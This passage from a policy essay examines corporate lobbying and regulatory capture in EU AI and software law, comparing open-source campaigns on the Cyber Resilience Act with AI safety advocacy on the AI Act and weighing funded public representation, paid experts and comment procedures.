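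Supporters clearly wanted the open-source exemption for AI models, which Parliament's 2023 position had not included. But the exemption probably has little direct effect on safety, so it is hard to show that it does the public much harm.

Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the laws a legislature has passed could serve as the measure of the public interest. This works for enforcement and standards, where officials may drift from what legislators intended, but it can't be used to detect when a company has succeeded in shaping the law itself.

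Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard for proving capture may miss some real cases. In the EU it probably misses many, because legislators settle the text in closed meetings and lobbyists have little reason to publish what they asked for. Failing to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen.

### How AI companies try to influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, mostly about the United States. They asked which methods AI companies were using to influence policy, and counted the interviews in which experts considered each one important:

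| Method | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer discussion towards certain problems or solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials at private meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and access to computing influence what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise helpful ones |
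| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and events or build ties with journalists |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Those who worried about capture mainly expected weak rules or none, whereas Stigler emphasised strict rules that keep out competitors. Only three discussed companies using regulation against rivals, and one of them thought paperwork was irrelevant as a barrier when a training run costs a billion dollars.

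An expert at a European think tank said industry had tried to weaken the AI Act by getting legislators to define the open-source exemption broadly. This is one person's view, but it shows how the same request can serve both volunteers and large companies. A legislator who hears it from a volunteer may not realise how much a company stands to gain.

The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is also hard to apply in practice, because people who disagree about what the rules are for will not agree on when a company has distorted them. The experts interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

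Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Their counts indicate what informed outsiders noticed but are weak evidence of which methods worked. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar caution. It found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can document what companies attempted, but they seldom show whether a rule would have been different without those attempts.

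### Which advantages carry over to AI safety

Some of what helped open-source groups with the Cyber Resilience Act is available to AI safety groups, but the strongest advantages mostly aren't.

| | Open-source groups and the Cyber Resilience Act | AI safety groups and the AI Act | Does the advantage carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | New duties and possible fines for identifiable people and foundations | Spread over the whole population, and uncertain | No |
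| Special knowledge | How people build and maintain free software | How to test models and assess severe risks | Partly |
| Precise request | Short changes to the text, such as allowing paid support | Possible for testing and access, harder for acceptable risk | Mostly |
| Allies in industry | Manufacturers that depend on free code | A few developers, and perhaps companies that build on their models | Sometimes |
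| Threat to leave | Volunteers could stop publishing | None | No |
| Legitimacy | Unpaid work that nearly everyone uses | Concern for people who could suffer harm | Partly |

Safety researchers have less access to the relevant facts than open-source maintainers had. In 2023 officials could learn how an open-source project worked by asking its maintainers, and its code and discussions were public. An AI company may be the only one that knows how it trained a model or what went wrong in an internal test. Safety researchers can test published models and those they have permission to examine, but they can't report incidents they don't know about. Legal powers to demand information therefore matter more than inviting researchers to more meetings.

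The open-source campaigners did best when they gave officials a precisely worded sentence that solved a specific problem, and this is probably the most useful thing for safety groups to copy. Safety groups can draft similar wording for a duty to use outside evaluators, or for a right for the Commission to check a company's test results. They will find it harder to draft a sentence defining how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, because they don't agree on the answer.

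Allies are harder to find because a safety duty usually costs the company that has to follow it, though there are exceptions. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing would also apply to its competitors. A European company that builds a product on someone else's model may want that model's developer to do more testing, much as volunteers wanted manufacturers to bear the costs of certification. Safety groups have reason to seek allies among such customers, provided they check that the customers' proposals do more than shift costs to others.

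Open-source developers could also threaten to withdraw something valuable. There was little evidence for the warnings that they would block access from Europe, but no politician wanted to test them. Safety groups have no comparable product to withhold, while AI companies can delay a model's release in Europe, so this advantage mostly helps industry. Employees of AI companies are a partial exception, because skilled engineers who threaten to resign over safety can put pressure on their employer in a way that an outside group cannot.

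Public sympathy helped the volunteers' legitimacy, since it seems unfair to fine someone for giving software away. An AI safety group can point to the people its proposals would protect, but it usually can't show that they asked for its help. If the danger is in the future, there may be no victims yet to speak for themselves.

An exemption takes effect as soon as it is law, and volunteers can then ignore the subject. But a duty to test models needs standards, skilled inspectors and a regulator willing to act, and companies can press for changes at every stage. In the invented example, opponents of a rule might have to win only once, while its supporters would need another 500,000 euros every year to defend it.

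### Volunteers as advisers and as representatives

The case for listening to volunteers rests on their expertise and openness. Many maintainers have spent years dealing with vulnerabilities, and some don't depend on an AI company for their income. They usually argue in public, so outsiders can check their reasons and see who disagreed. Debian published how many people preferred each position, which few trade associations would do.

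Research on American rule-making suggests that regulators can get useful evidence from people outside industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This undermines the assumption that companies always bring the best evidence to a consultation, although a citation can be irrelevant or wrong, and the study doesn't single out open-source volunteers.

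Tran and colleagues distinguish issue advocates, who present evidence for a preferred policy and narrow the choice, from honest brokers, who set out more options and the evidence for each. In both EU campaigns the open-source organisations were issue advocates, since they mainly wanted relief from duties. That is a legitimate role, but an official who mistakes an advocate for an honest broker may think that someone is already representing the public's interest in safety.

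One objection to giving volunteers that role concerns the exemptions. A developer who publishes AI models has an interest in whether the law requires testing before publication. Some of the groups accepted risk assessments in 2023 but later signed the companies' letter, which left out testing, so the public can't rely on them to keep asking for testing.

Developers also disagree about AI risk. Some think publishing a model is the best way to find its faults, while others worry most that nobody can recall it afterwards. Debian's developers were almost evenly split on a law about software, a subject they all knew well. A community voting on the danger of biological attacks would probably be more divided and less qualified to judge. If its paid staff chose a position instead, they would speak more for themselves than for the volunteers.

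The most serious objection is that the people who would suffer the harm did not elect the open-source foundations that would represent them. They include patients in a hospital that has to close after a cyberattack and people whom an automated system wrongly rejected for a job. Safety organisations are also unelected, and Carpenter and Moss note that activists may value safety or the environment more highly than the public does, so they too could push a regulator away from what the public wants. Only elected politicians have a general mandate to decide how much safety is worth paying for.

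This objection matters less when volunteers only give advice. Expert advisers need knowledge and honesty about their conflicts of interest, but they don't need to be elected. Volunteers can advise well on software security, and on AI systems they have tested themselves. They are a poor choice as the public's only representatives on whether developers should be free to publish powerful models, because they are a party to that dispute.

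### Paying for a public voice

In 1958 the political scientist V. O. Key, whom Olson quotes, remarked that lobbyists for American electricity companies were "eternally on the job" while those for consumers were conspicuously absent. Public money is the most direct solution to Olson's problem, because taxes make everyone pay the half-cent. The EU already funds consumer representation in standard-setting on a small scale, giving the consumer body ANEC about a third of a cent per EU resident each year.

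The money has paid for ANEC's experts to attend the meetings on AI standards, but it hasn't given them a vote, and it isn't clear how much influence they have had. A similar grant for an AI safety organisation might cost a million or two a year. It would leave the organisation dependent on politicians who might cut its funding after an embarrassing report, so a grant lasting several years would be safer than an annual one.

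Paying individual participants is cheaper. In *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2023) recommended a group of around 30 members, including independent experts and civil society organisations, to help enforce the EU's law on online platforms. Experts who asked for compensation would receive it, and the money could come from the supervisory fees the largest platforms pay to the Commission. Paying 30 people 500 euros a day for 20 days a year would cost 300,000 euros. The digital industry spent more than 300 times as much on EU lobbying in 2023.

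An advantage of fees is that companies pay without choosing who receives the money. But Vergnolle's report makes recommendations, so it is not evidence that paid experts improve enforcement. Payment also can't make up for selecting experts poorly, and experts who want another term may hesitate to criticise the Commission that appoints them. Fixed terms and published reasons for each appointment would reduce this risk.

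A regulator can reserve seats easily, but using one can take a lot of staff time. The three open-source foundations in the Commission's expert group could use their seats because they already had staff. A volunteer group without staff might get a seat but miss most of the meetings. Another risk is that officials will treat whoever holds a single seat as speaking for everyone outside industry.

Nobody can yet say how much the foundations' seats achieved. Seats would probably be more useful before the Commission writes a proposal. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this early stage was potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like.

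Public drafts with written replies have the longest record, because American agencies must consider the comments they receive before making a rule. The record is mixed. A study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love concluded that agencies respond partly to protect their rules in court. But 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency told researchers that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

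Open comment periods draw more useful comments from some participants than from others. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 as too short to contain much substance. Individuals wrote about 80% of the removed comments. Volunteers who want influence should probably write one careful comment together, as the Perl security group did, because campaigns that send thousands of identical messages have little measurable effect.

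The burden falls mainly on officials. Each request or proposal in that collection drew about 340 comments on average, so an official spending half an hour on each comment would need about a month to read those on a single proposal. Companies could add to the burden by sending far more technical material than anyone can check. Wei and colleagues call this information overload, though only one of their interviewees mentioned it in connection with AI.

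Written replies to suggestions would still be useful in Europe, even if they rarely changed a rule, because officials would have to explain why they accepted some suggestions and rejected others. If the chairs of the AI Act's code of practice had published such reasons, outsiders could have judged whether they made the change on discrimination because companies requested it or because of the law's definition. This would make it easier to prove regulatory capture and to answer false accusations of it.

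None of these measures helps much if the regulator can't judge what it hears. Wei and colleagues therefore put more weight on technical expertise within government and civil society. A regulator that can test a model itself doesn't have to rely on companies or volunteers to learn what the model can do. This is the most expensive option, because skilled evaluators earn high salaries in industry. Some will leave for the companies they used to inspect, taking their contacts with them. Longer waiting periods before such moves would help, but they could discourage good people from joining the regulator.
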